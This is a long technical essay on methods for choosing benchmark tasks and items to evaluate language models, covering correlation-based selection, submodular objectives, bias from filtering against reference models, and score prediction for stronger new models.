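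The number 12 is less reliable. A rank correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance in ranks unexplained, and the near substitutes in the robotics audit had correlations above 0.85. The estimates are also imprecise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that with 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Even if the 16 combinations of model and scaffold were independent, the 95% interval around 0.7 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

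This rule selects benchmarks with low correlations, but noise also lowers correlations. Its first choice, CodePDE, has only five items, and two others of the 12, SLDBench and CyberGym, have eight and ten. Its second choice, LiveCodeBench, is nearly saturated, so small differences between models may decide its ranking. Some of these benchmarks may measure rare skills, but the rule would probably have picked them even if they didn't.

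In a second analysis, Shi and colleagues hid half the scores and predicted them from the rest. BFCL (a test of calling software functions), StrongReject and Reasoning Gym were among the eight easiest benchmarks to predict, with typical errors of 3 to 4 points, even though all three are also among the 12 "independent" benchmarks.

The contradiction probably comes from measuring prediction error in points. If all models score about the same, predictions will be close even when the order is impossible to predict. On task A in the invented table, guessing 95.8% for every model is off by at most 1.2 points but gives no ranking. Low prediction error therefore shows that a designer can estimate the scores without running the task, but not that another task gives the same ranking.

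### Two tests of knowledge about Taiwan

Two tests can be very highly correlated and still differ in ways that matter. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two multiple-choice tests. One uses questions from Taiwan's national examinations, in subjects such as medicine and law. The other covers everyday life, including food, transport rules and public figures. Across 107 models, the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.97, so by the usual measure one of them is redundant.

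Developers had tuned seven of the models for Taiwan. These seven ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on the everyday test than on the examinations, while the other 100 ranked half a place lower on average. One small tuned model, gemma-3-4B-T1-it, nearly matched the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on the everyday test, with 46.2% against 46.9%. On the examinations, it scored 46.5% and Llama scored 66.7%.

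The average gain of 6.9 places is fragile, because one model accounts for much of it and three of the seven rarely wrote their answers in the required format and scored near zero on both tests. When Huang and colleagues read every model's answers more leniently, the average gain grew to 15.6 places, so the effect doesn't seem to come from formatting.

A correlation of 0.97 leaves more room for such changes than it may seem. Without ties, the rank correlation of n models is

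rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 107 models and a correlation of 0.97, the average d² is about 57, which corresponds to a typical move of seven or eight places. A designer who only wants a broad ranking could drop the everyday test. One who wants to know whether tuning for Taiwan works would lose the evidence.

### Redundant for which models?

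The correlation of 0.97 is also inflated by the range of models, whose scores run from 0% to 96%. Suppose a model's score on each of two tasks is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill for that task, all unrelated to each other. If the two skills vary equally, then

correlation = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of skill)

With a standard deviation of 20 points for ability and 5 for each skill, the correlation is 400/425, or 0.94. Among models of similar strength, the standard deviation of ability might be only 5 points, and the correlation would be 25/50, or 0.5. The same tasks are nearly redundant for the first group of models but clearly different for the second.

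Huang and colleagues checked for this effect and found that the correlation fell to 0.89 among the top 20 models on the examinations and to 0.94 among the 27 that scored above 80%. The two tests still agree closely for strong models, though less closely than for the full list.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger contrast on MMBench, a test of image understanding divided into separate skills. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but correlations were noticeably lower among the 50 strongest. They suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models share the basics and differ in more specialised skills.

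The correlation between two tasks can change sign depending on which models are compared. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MuSR tests reasoning about short stories. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between them over all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known models. In the smaller group, models that do well on one test tend to do worse on the other, so dropping either would favour the models that do well on the one that remains.

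Other overlaps are more stable. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96 on the full leaderboard, and at between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of seven groups that Sha and Zhao formed by model family, size and similar criteria. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall ranking much the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946, but the model in first place fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

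## Choosing a small set that predicts the rest

Some designers are happy with an existing suite but want to get its scores with less testing. They can run each new model on a few tasks and predict its scores on the others. The best tasks for this are the ones that most accurately predict the remaining scores, whether or not models differ widely on them.

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Alex Smola compares several rules for choosing such tasks. All except random choice use the correlations between task scores across the reference models. A linear regression based on the same correlations then predicts a new model's other scores from its scores on the chosen tasks. The measure of accuracy is R² on held-out models, where guessing the reference models' average on every task would score 0. Smola first rescales each task's scores to the same spread, so a task on which models nearly tie counts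 as much as one on which they differ widely.

### Seven tests

Smola illustrates the rules with seven tests. Three are near-duplicate chemistry tests, two are weakly related to chemistry, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the last correlates with none of the others. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.2 with each weakly related test. The two weakly related tests are uncorrelated with each other. The noisy average correlates at 0.7 with each of them and at 0.28 with each chemistry test.

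Facility location is named after the problem of opening a few facilities so that every customer is near one. For a selected set A, it is

FL(A) = Σⱼ max over i in A of max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tasks i and j. Each task in the suite contributes its correlation with the selected task that matches it best. Negative correlations count as zero, and a selected task contributes 1 for itself.

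Explained variance is

EV(A) = Σⱼ R²(j | A)

where R²(j | A) is the share of task j's variance that a regression on all the selected tasks together explains. If the correlations were exactly right, the R² on the unselected tasks would be (EV − k)/(N − k) for k selected tasks out of N. Maximising explained variance would then be the same as maximising accuracy. Facility location is a simpler approximation that uses only one stand-in per task. Smola calls both of them coverage objectives.

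Entropy and mutual information come from sensor placement, where engineers want a few sensors to provide as much information as possible. If R is the correlation matrix of all tasks, R_A the part for the selected tasks and R_B the part for the others, then

entropy(A) = log det R_A

mutual information(A) = ½ log( det R_A × det R_B / det R )

The determinant, det, shows how independently a group of tasks varies. For two tasks with correlation r, it is 1 − r², so it is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are exact copies. Entropy is therefore highest when the selected tasks are unrelated to each other. Mutual information is highest when the group of selected tasks and the group of unselected tasks predict each other well.

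Smola selects greedily with each objective, adding whichever test raises it most. The table shows the numbers behind the first choices.

| Candidate | Facility location gain, first pick | Facility location gain after one chemistry test | Variance left unexplained by one chemistry test | R² from all other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry test | 3.58 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Weakly related test | 2.30 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
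| Average of the two | 3.24 | 1.72 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Facility location starts with a chemistry test, which stands in for its two near copies, and then adds the average, which stands in for both weakly related tests. Explained variance leads to the same choices. Entropy is the same for each test on its own, so Smola breaks the tie by explained variance and again starts with chemistry. The next pick is the outlier, because it has the most unexplained variance.

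Selection by mutual information starts with the average, because the other tests predict it best. The second choice is a chemistry test. The third is another chemistry test, which repeats the first chemistry test but is easy to predict from the remaining one.

The coverage objectives pick the outlier as their third test, when little else is left to cover. With these correlations, their three tests give an R² of 0.70 on the remaining four, compared with 0.59 for the three tests chosen by entropy and 0.48 for the three chosen by mutual information.

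### What greedy selection guarantees

Checking every possible set is impractical for a large suite, since there are about 70 trillion ways to choose ten tasks from 114. Greedy selection works well if the objective has diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that a task never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. In the example, a chemistry test adds 3.58 to an empty set but only 0.05 to a set that already contains a near copy of it.

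For facility location, greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the highest value possible for a set of the same size. This is because each of its k picks closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the current value and the highest one. Adding all k tasks of the best set would close the gap, and because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the whole gap. At least one of those tasks must therefore close 1/k of it or more, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always below 1/e. With five picks, it is at most 33%.

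Greedy selection usually does much better than this. When Smola checked every possible set of three tasks on four score matrices, the greedy set's facility location value averaged at least 98.8% of the best set's.

The guarantee applies only to the objective calculated from the estimated correlations. If those estimates are wrong, a nearly optimal set can still predict new models' scores badly. Part of the guaranteed value also comes from the selected tasks themselves, since each automatically contributes 1.

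None of the other three objectives has such a guarantee for ordinary greedy selection. Explained variance isn't submodular, because one task can make another more useful. For example, a reading test may provide no information about arithmetic on its own, but when it is combined with a test of word problems, which needs both skills, the regression can subtract the reading part and recover the arithmetic. In Smola's data, 10% to 14% of the candidates' gains grew after a pick. Mutual information can fall when a task is added. In a suite of two tasks, selecting both reduces it to zero because there is no task left to predict.

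### Eleven score matrices

Smola tested the four objectives and three simpler methods on 11 score matrices built from public results. For each matrix, Smola split the models 50 times, using about nine-tenths to estimate correlations and choose tasks and holding out the rest. The table gives the average R² with five selected tasks on the four main matrices.

| Score matrix | Models × tasks | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
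|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text embeddings) | 263 × 56 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 × 114 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress (papers and model cards) | 83 × 49 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola compared the methods in 32 combinations of matrix and number of tasks. Facility location was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information or the simpler methods, and was significantly better than each of them in 15 to 22 cases. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six cases, but by at most 0.005. The 32 cases are not independent, because some of the matrices share tasks and models.

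Facility location's picks are also easy to check. On MMLU, it chose the same five subjects in all 50 splits. Either professional psychology or "miscellaneous", two of those five, was the best stand-in for 48 of the other 52 subjects.

On the combined leaderboards, mutual information usually led to a first pick that predicted the other tasks poorly. This pick was the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that a language model grades. The other tasks predicted that score with an estimated R² of 0.95, but that score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. MMLU's astronomy questions, the usual first pick under explained variance, reached 0.53. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy for small sets. Smola withdrew the recommendation after finding that rounding errors had decided entropy's first pick, which should have been a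 tie.

Random selection did well when choosing several tasks. On MTEB, facility location beat it by 0.157 with one task, but by only 0.023 with five, a difference that was not significant. Scores on such suites vary in only a few main ways, and most random sets of five tasks capture them. On MMLU, random selection beat a method that takes the tasks with the highest average correlations, by 0.890 to 0.875, because that method keeps picking tasks that are nearly copies of each other.

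No method significantly beat random selection on BenchPress, where too few models have scores on the same tasks to estimate the correlations between tasks well. Based on those estimates, the five tasks chosen by explained variance should have predicted the rest with an R² of 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085. On MMLU, the R² estimated in the same way was off by only 0.001. A benchmark designer who is missing many scores should therefore test a selection on held-out models before relying on it.

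### Newer models and unequal costs

A benchmark designer has to choose tasks before new models exist, but random splits mix old and new models. Smola therefore used 30 early models to choose five tasks from HELM Lite, a general suite of language model tests, and predicted the scores of 61 later models. R² was 0.718 when the tasks were chosen by facility location, 0.509 by mutual information and 0.382 at random.

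These figures partly reflect general progress. If new models score higher on everything, a prediction that captures only this improvement beats one that uses the old average. Facility location's R² falls to 0.371 when measured against the new models' own average, but is still the highest of the methods. On a collection of benchmark results from Epoch AI, a research group, no method's adjusted R² was above zero for models released from January 2025 onward.

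A selection can also fail on new kinds of task. When Smola hid one type of MTEB task at a time from the selection, the tasks that facility location chose predicted the hidden type no better than random ones did (R² of 0.668 against 0.676). R² rose to 0.707 when tasks of that type were included among those to be predicted but still could not be selected.

Subject size matters most when the budget is small. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, and 1% of the suite is about 140 questions, enough for one small subject. At this budget, choosing by facility location gain per question gave an R² of 0.836, compared with 0.707 for random selection. Ranking the subjects without regard to size, then taking whatever fitted the budget, gave 0.373. At budgets of 2% to 5%, taking the smallest subjects first beat facility location by at most 0.006.

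A version of the greedy guarantee still holds under a budget, but it is half as strong, at about 32% of the best value. However, the number of questions can be a poor measure of how much computation an evaluation takes. On HELM Lite, its rank correlation with the number of tokens models processed was only 0.14.

### Five scores instead of a full scorecard

Zeng and Papailiopoulos apply the same idea to the scores that developers publish with new models. Their program converts percentages to log-odds and starts from the average level of each model and benchmark. It then adds a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. They use two because that predicted hidden scores best.

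They chose benchmarks greedily, each time adding the one that most reduced the median prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points across all known scores. A cheaper set replaced Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and had an error of 4.55 points.

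Both errors are probably lower than they would be for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose and tested the sets on the same matrix, and warn that the results don't show how well a fixed set would transfer. They also count the scores on the five benchmarks as predictions with zero error. The largest errors also have little effect on a median, which may help explain why these results look so much better than Smola's on BenchPress, an earlier and smaller version of their matrix.

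A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each one only models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one randomly chosen score revealed, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. But the revealed scores again count as zero errors, which lowers the median. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third-smallest error among the 15 predicted scores.

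### Selection without a score matrix

All these methods need results from many earlier models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BENTO*, avoid this by measuring how tasks affect each other in a single model. They show the model a few solved examples from one task, ask it questions from another, and record its score. Repeating this for every pair gives each task a profile of how much its examples help on the others. They treat tasks with similar profiles as similar, then use facility location to choose a small set.

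The method reduced MMLU to 5% of its tasks, and the resulting scores differed from the full scores by less than 4% on average. Differences between models were less reliable. Llama-2-13b led Llama-2-7b by 8.5 points on the full benchmark (54.5 to 46.0) but by only 4.1 on the reduced one (53.9 to 49.8). Zhao and colleagues use the average on the selected tasks directly as the estimate, which assumes that tasks are about equally difficult. A regression could correct for unequal difficulty, but fitting one would require scores from earlier models, which the method is meant to avoid needing.

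### When the aim is a wide gap or a new ranking

If all seven tests have the same spread, the spread-times-novelty rule from the robotics audit picks the outlier right after the first chemistry test, as entropy does. The outlier is useful to a designer looking for differences between models that the other tests miss, but it doesn't help predict other scores. Facility location would pick it even later in a suite with more groups of related tests.

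The coverage objectives can also favour tasks that don't separate models. In the invented table, the first-step value of facility location is nearly as high for A (4.84) as for C (5.02), although scores on A differ by only 2 points, which may be mostly luck. The designer therefore has to decide whether the selection is meant to predict other scores or to separate models before choosing a rule. The two aims overlap somewhat, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that benchmarks with a wider spread were harder to predict. A designer who wants accurate scores on those benchmarks may have to run them anyway.

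Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, used wide gaps and new rankings as targets for writing new tasks. They scored each candidate by

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Difficulty is the best model's error rate. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies a regression predicts from existing datasets. The weight of 10 puts the three terms on similar scales.

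GPT-4 proposed topics and wrote questions from sources such as Wikipedia articles, which the tested models couldn't see. It then used one model's accuracy on each topic to propose harder ones. Li and colleagues kept out obscure topics by requiring each knowledge topic to have a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. Each run cost about $15.

The generated history questions scored higher than MMLU's history subjects on novelty (0.39 against 0.05), difficulty (0.44 against 0.10) and separability (0.042 against 0.031). Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics tests but 16th on a set about Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Li and colleagues say the improvements hold in every domain, but their table shows that separability fell in mathematics (from 0.178 to 0.122) and difficulty fell in the multilingual tests (from 0.606 to 0.113).

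Some of the novelty may also be due to chance, because each topic had only 50 questions during the search. An accuracy near 50% therefore had a standard error of 7 points, while models' accuracies on the history questions were typically only about 4 points from their mean. The novelty score, like the robotics audit's rule, does not distinguish errors of this size from new information.

Sha and Zhao choose items only for the variety of their results. Their greedy rule keeps adding the item that most increases the effective number of dimensions. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, 50 items chosen this way had 37.8 effective dimensions, against 4.2 for randomly chosen items. But their formula for purely random results, items × models / (items + models), gives 37.7 for 50 items and 153 models. The selected items' results therefore look about as varied as chance would produce, and much of that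 variety may be noise. The selected items still ranked the models much as the full test did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85.

Sha and Zhao chose items using the weaker 60% of models, then used those items to rank the stronger 40%. With 100 items from SWE-bench, their rule reached a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for random selection. They recommend the rule only when a benchmark has more than 3 effective dimensions and the budget covers at least a tenth of the items. Otherwise, random selection is good enough. BFCL has only 1.5 effective dimensions, and 8% of its items are enough to reach a tau of 0.95 with the full ranking. Reaching the same tau on BigCodeBench takes 56%.

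Choosing the items with the highest variance worked very badly on the stronger models. For items marked right or wrong, variance is highest at a pass rate of 50%, so this method resembles the mid-range rule, which did well on held-out agents. Choosing by variance likely failed because items that half of the weaker models pass are too easy to separate the stronger ones.

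## How the choice depends on the models used to make it

Critics could cite the failure of Sha and Zhao's high-variance items as a reason to object to selection in general. A performance gap or pass rate describes a particular group of models at a particular date, so it reflects partly the tasks and partly those models' luck and particular weaknesses. Selecting tasks by these figures builds that luck and those weaknesses into the test. The test may then be unfair to those models, because it collects items they happened to fail, and its scores will go out of date when better models arrive.

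The choice of task clearly depends on the models used to make it, since the task that best separates models in the invented table changes with which models the designer compares. Whether the rest of the argument describes a serious problem depends on how large these effects are and whether a designer can correct for them.

### Selecting on luck

Suppose six models each have a 50% chance of solving any given item in a set of 1,000, independently of each other. The chance that all six fail a given item is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, so a designer who keeps only the items that every model failed will have about 16. These items are no harder than the other 984, so if the same six models try them again, each will solve about half of them.

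Picking the task with the widest gap out of many has a similar effect. Suppose two models are tested on 20 tasks, and the real gaps between them vary about as much as the measurement errors do. The task with the widest measured gap probably has a fairly wide real gap, but it probably also had a large error in the same direction. On average, only half of the measured gap is real, so a 15-point gap will typically shrink to 7 or 8 points when the designer tests both models on fresh items from the same source.

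This kind of luck also affects real benchmarks. The models that Phan and colleagues used for screening later solved a few of the exact-answer questions that they had all failed during screening, because their answers vary from run to run.

Huang and colleagues doubled the number of tokens a model could use on questions about accounting and audit law. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, but individual results changed much more. The model gave readable answers to 130 questions it had previously failed to answer readably, and no longer gave readable answers to 103 others. A filter based on the first run would have counted all 130 as failures. The higher limit may explain some of this change, but it can't easily explain the 103 losses.

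### Repeated runs, separate data and honest cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to run each model more than once on every item. If the six models in the example try every item twice, the chance that all 12 attempts at an item fail is 1 in 4,096, so the designer should expect to keep an average of 0.25 items instead of 16. Many agent benchmarks lack repeated runs. Terminal-Bench has five attempts per item, but Ndzomga notes that most of the other benchmarks in that study record only one, which makes their pass rates noisier.

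Repeated runs don't remove the luck in which items a task contains. If a task has only 50 items and they happen to suit one model, that model will do well every time. A designer who is choosing whole tasks can split each task's items in half, choose tasks by the scores on one half, and report the scores on the other. The reported gaps are then free of the luck that influenced the choice of tasks. A designer who is choosing single items can't split an item, but can use one set of runs to choose and another to score.

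Designers can also use nested cross-validation, as Ndzomga did, which means choosing items without using the results of the models set aside for testing. Suppose 1,000 items have nothing to do with ability. With 20 models, the item that best tracks overall scores will still have a correlation of about 0.65 with them by chance. If the designer picks this item using all 20 models and then sets some aside for testing, the item will seem to work, because the designer used the test models' results to pick it. If the designer sets models aside first and picks an item using only the others, the chosen item will have no real relation to the test models' scores. Ndzomga attributes the weaker results of greedy selection to overfitting, or fitting the quirks of the reference models.

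These remedies deal only with luck, so they don't help when the reference models reliably fail an item for reasons that don't apply to other models.

### Filtering against a single model

Around 2020, several designers made tests harder by removing items that were easy for one strong model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the side effects on four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter.

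AFLite uses the filter model to turn each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the training data, then predict the answers from these lists. AFLite removes the questions that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until it finds few more to remove.

Stronger filters generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter, even when the model that did the filtering was left out. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models. They also point out that when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

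Models did especially badly on the tests they had filtered themselves. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking and none rose, though the weakest had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues trained the tested copy of each model separately from the copy that did the filtering, so the two probably shared weaknesses from their common pretraining.

ANLI, for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model, shows signs of the same bias. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on them, whereas a model that merely found the questions difficult would score about as well as guessing.

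These results come from models that are small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and from filters that used one model at a time. Newer filters often use several, which should spread the penalty among those models. Phang and colleagues proposed using several models but didn't test it.

There is little recent evidence on the same bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families to filter its questions. It compared 15 models from those families with three outside models and attributed the differences to capability, not filtering. Three outside models are too few to establish this. A family could also gain from the filtering and still score lower because its models were less safe to begin with.

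Filters can also favour the models that do the filtering. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems limited to those GPT-5 could solve, in one attempt for easier problems and in at least one of three for hard ones. The researchers expect such problems to favour GPT-5's family, but they didn't measure by how much. They intend the set for training, not benchmarking. Hard problems can also pass partly by luck, since one that GPT-5 solves 30% of the time has a 66% chance of being included.

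### Seven models and 1,696 questions

Huang and colleagues tested for this bias when they built their multiple-choice test of everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven reference models got wrong. To see whether the selection was unfair to those models, they repeated it with one model left out at a time and then tested that model on the result. They report figures for six of the seven:

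| Model left out | All 2,665 items (%) | Items chosen without it (%) | Other six models on those items (%) | Gap (points) | Published 1,696 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 54.7 | +20.7 | 74.6 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 56.2 | +5.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 53.1 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 57.2 | −1.2 | 54.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 57.1 | −2.9 | 51.8 |
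| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 54.7 | −1.8 | 46.9 |

When left out, four of the models scored within about 3 points of the others' average, and the strongest, Mistral-Large, scored 20.7 points above it. Huang and colleagues conclude that selection has almost no bias for middling models and that strong models still stand out. The only change in the ranking was that Gemma-3-27B moved ahead of Nemotron by 0.2 points.

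But the gap also depends on ability, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean a small bias. Gemma-3-27B scored about 3.6 points below the average of the other six models on the full set. On the items chosen without it, it matched their average, so leaving it out of the selection improved its score relative to theirs.

A better measure of the bias compares each model's score on the published questions with its score on questions chosen without it. Taking part in the selection lowered Mistral-Large's score by 0.8 points and Llama's by 6.0. Including Llama adds 191 questions that only Llama got wrong, while including Mistral-Large adds only 17 that only Mistral-Large got wrong. The drop is therefore largest for models that fail many questions that every other reference model gets right.

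The selection can't change the order of the seven reference models. It removed 969 questions that all seven had answered correctly, which lowered each model's count of correct answers equally. Comparisons with other models are less reliable. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which they had not used in the selection. It scored 72.0% on the full set, against 73.9% for gemma-4-31B, but both scored 59.0% on the published set.

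The selection erased gemma-4-31B's lead, although Huang and colleagues present this tie as evidence that the ranking survived. Like every reference model, gemma-4-31B had by definition solved all 969 removed questions, while Qwen3.8-27B had missed about 50. A 1.9-point lead could be chance, but the selection would have erased a real lead in the same way. The objection is therefore right that selection penalises reference models, although the penalty is usually only a few points under a mild rule like this one. A designer who needs to compare a reference model with an outside one can avoid the problem by using the full set.

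### How long a selection lasts

Huang and colleagues fixed their group of reference models on 24 August 2026, when those models' scores on the published test ran from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October, 108 models had taken the test. Of these, 22 scored above that range, with a high of 91.6%, and only 29 scored within it.

The test still separated models. Among those that reliably answered in the required format, scores differed by up to 66 points. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two lifetimes. The calibration lifetime is how long a stated range of scores still describes current models, which they put at about six weeks. The discriminative lifetime is how long the test can tell models apart, which they expect to be much longer.

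Neither lifetime is well established. The seven reference models all had open weights, so some stronger closed models may have been above the range from the start. Seven weeks is too short to show that the test will separate models for a long time. A 66-point spread between the strongest and weakest models that follow the format also doesn't guarantee a useful spread among the best ones.

A designer can keep a selection useful for longer by updating it. Huang and colleagues publish the difficulty of each item so that others can choose a new subset for newer models without writing new questions. Ndzomga suggests starting with the results of five to ten agents, although a selection that stays stable for all later comparisons needs closer to 15. After that, the designer should occasionally run the full benchmark and choose again if the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark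 falls below 0.75. Sudden jumps in ability can make a selection obsolete faster than gradual progress does, so the release of a major new model is a good time for a full run.

### Models stronger than any reference model

Developers most need an accurate score when their new model is better than every earlier one. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods for predicting a full score from a few items in this situation. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They chose the reference models and the new models at random in one test, and used the weakest half as reference models and the top 30% as new models in the other.

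The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods. Lasso is a regression that selects items by giving most of them a weight of zero. GP-IRT combines item response theory with items chosen to represent groups of similar ones.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
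| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets did best on similar models, but on stronger models its error was nearly three times that of a plain random sample. Testing more items hardly helped, so the errors weren't mainly due to small samples.

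A likely cause is that a regression can't determine how to weight items on which the reference models never differed. Suppose all the reference models failed the same 40 of a benchmark's 100 items, so their scores depended entirely on the other 60. If a new model solves 55 of those 60 and 30 of the 40, its real score is 85, but the formula gives the 40 items no weight and predicts 55. The prediction would be just as wrong if the new model were run on all 100 items.

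AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, avoids this failure by starting from the new model's own average on a random sample. It then uses the reference models' results to estimate whether the sample was easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. If the benchmark has N items and the sample has n, the estimate is

estimate = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (predicted score on the other items − predicted score on the sampled items)

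Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 of 1,000 items. A regression fitted to its answers on those 50 predicts 58% on the sampled items and 54% on the rest, so the sample was probably a little too easy. The corrected estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (54 − 58), or 56.2%. If the predictions are poor, the correction helps little, but it doesn't pull the estimate towards the scores of weaker models.

AIPW beat the plain random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only 0.6 points on average. For stronger models, doubling the random sample to 100 items gave an average error of 3.1 points, lower than any of the methods with 50 items.

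Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern with a newer method. It chooses items that are informative about the full score but not about each other, then predicts the score from them with a regression that also uses pairs of items. With a tenth of the items and 30 reference models, its typical error was 1.9 points on similar models and 11.4 on stronger ones. The error of a random sample rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because the paper uses some of the same leaderboard data as Zhang and colleagues.

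The method's rankings also became less accurate, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.84 to 0.51, whereas a random sample's fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. Strong models are often closer together and harder to rank, which probably doesn't explain the method's drop, because it would have lowered the random sample's tau as well.

Bowyer and colleagues also left out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, which raised the error only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. A model's strength therefore matters much more than whether it comes from an unfamiliar developer.

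The problem is usually less severe than both studies suggest, because few designers would use only the weaker half of existing models as a reference, and a new release is rarely so far ahead of all earlier models. When Bowyer and colleagues used the bottom 70%, the error fell to 8.6 points, still more than twice that of a random sample. Rankings under the mid-range rule also remained reliable when Ndzomga added agents in order of submission. Researchers now test new methods in similar ways. *BayesAME* (2026), for example, sets aside the ten best models as targets and discards the next 20% to create a gap between the targets and the remaining models.

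Another approach is to choose different items for each new model. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) first gives every new model the same few items, ten in its main experiments. It then finds the reference models that answered them most similarly, and uses those models' results to choose more items. In tests with 20 to 40 items, this reduced the average error by 31.4% compared with the best of three simpler methods. But the paper divided the models into reference and test models at random, so it provides no evidence about models stronger than all the reference models. Such a model may not have a close match among them.

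A designer who expects a new model to beat all the reference models should therefore use a random sample of the full benchmark, with or without the AIPW correction, or run all of it. After a full run, the designer can use the results to choose a better subset for later models.

### What to publish

Readers can judge these biases only if the designer names the reference models, including their versions and settings, and gives the date of the selection. They also need the exact selection rule, including any thresholds and the number of runs behind each pass rate. A leaderboard should mark the reference models, since they may be at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues already mark gpt-oss-120b, though for a different reason. It wrote the draft questions, so it may have an advantage on them.

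Item-level results are the most useful part, and they should cover the discarded items too. Without scores on all 2,665 Taiwan questions, nobody could tell that the selection had erased gemma-4-31B's lead. Ndzomga recommends a single plain file with a row for each agent on each item, listing the outcome, model, scaffold and submission date. Benchmark operators have this information once they have run the tests, and anyone could use it to repeat the selection with different models.

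## Hard tasks that turn out to be broken

An item that every model failed may not be hard. The models may have been unlucky, or the item may be defective. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program rejects correct solutions, even a perfect model fails. A designer who keeps only the items with the lowest pass rates therefore keeps nearly all the broken items and discards most of the sound ones.

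### How a difficulty filter concentrates defects

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share b of all items is broken and every model fails them. Every model also fails a share f of the sound items. Among the items that no model passes,

share broken = b / ( b + (1 − b) × f )

If 3% of 1,000 items are broken, every model fails those 30. If every model also fails the same 97 (10%) of the 970 sound items, a filter for items that no model passes keeps 127 items, and 30 of them (24%) are broken.

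The problem gets worse as models improve, because they solve more of the sound items but none of the broken ones. If f falls to 2%, the filter keeps only about 19 sound items, and 61% of the items it keeps are broken.

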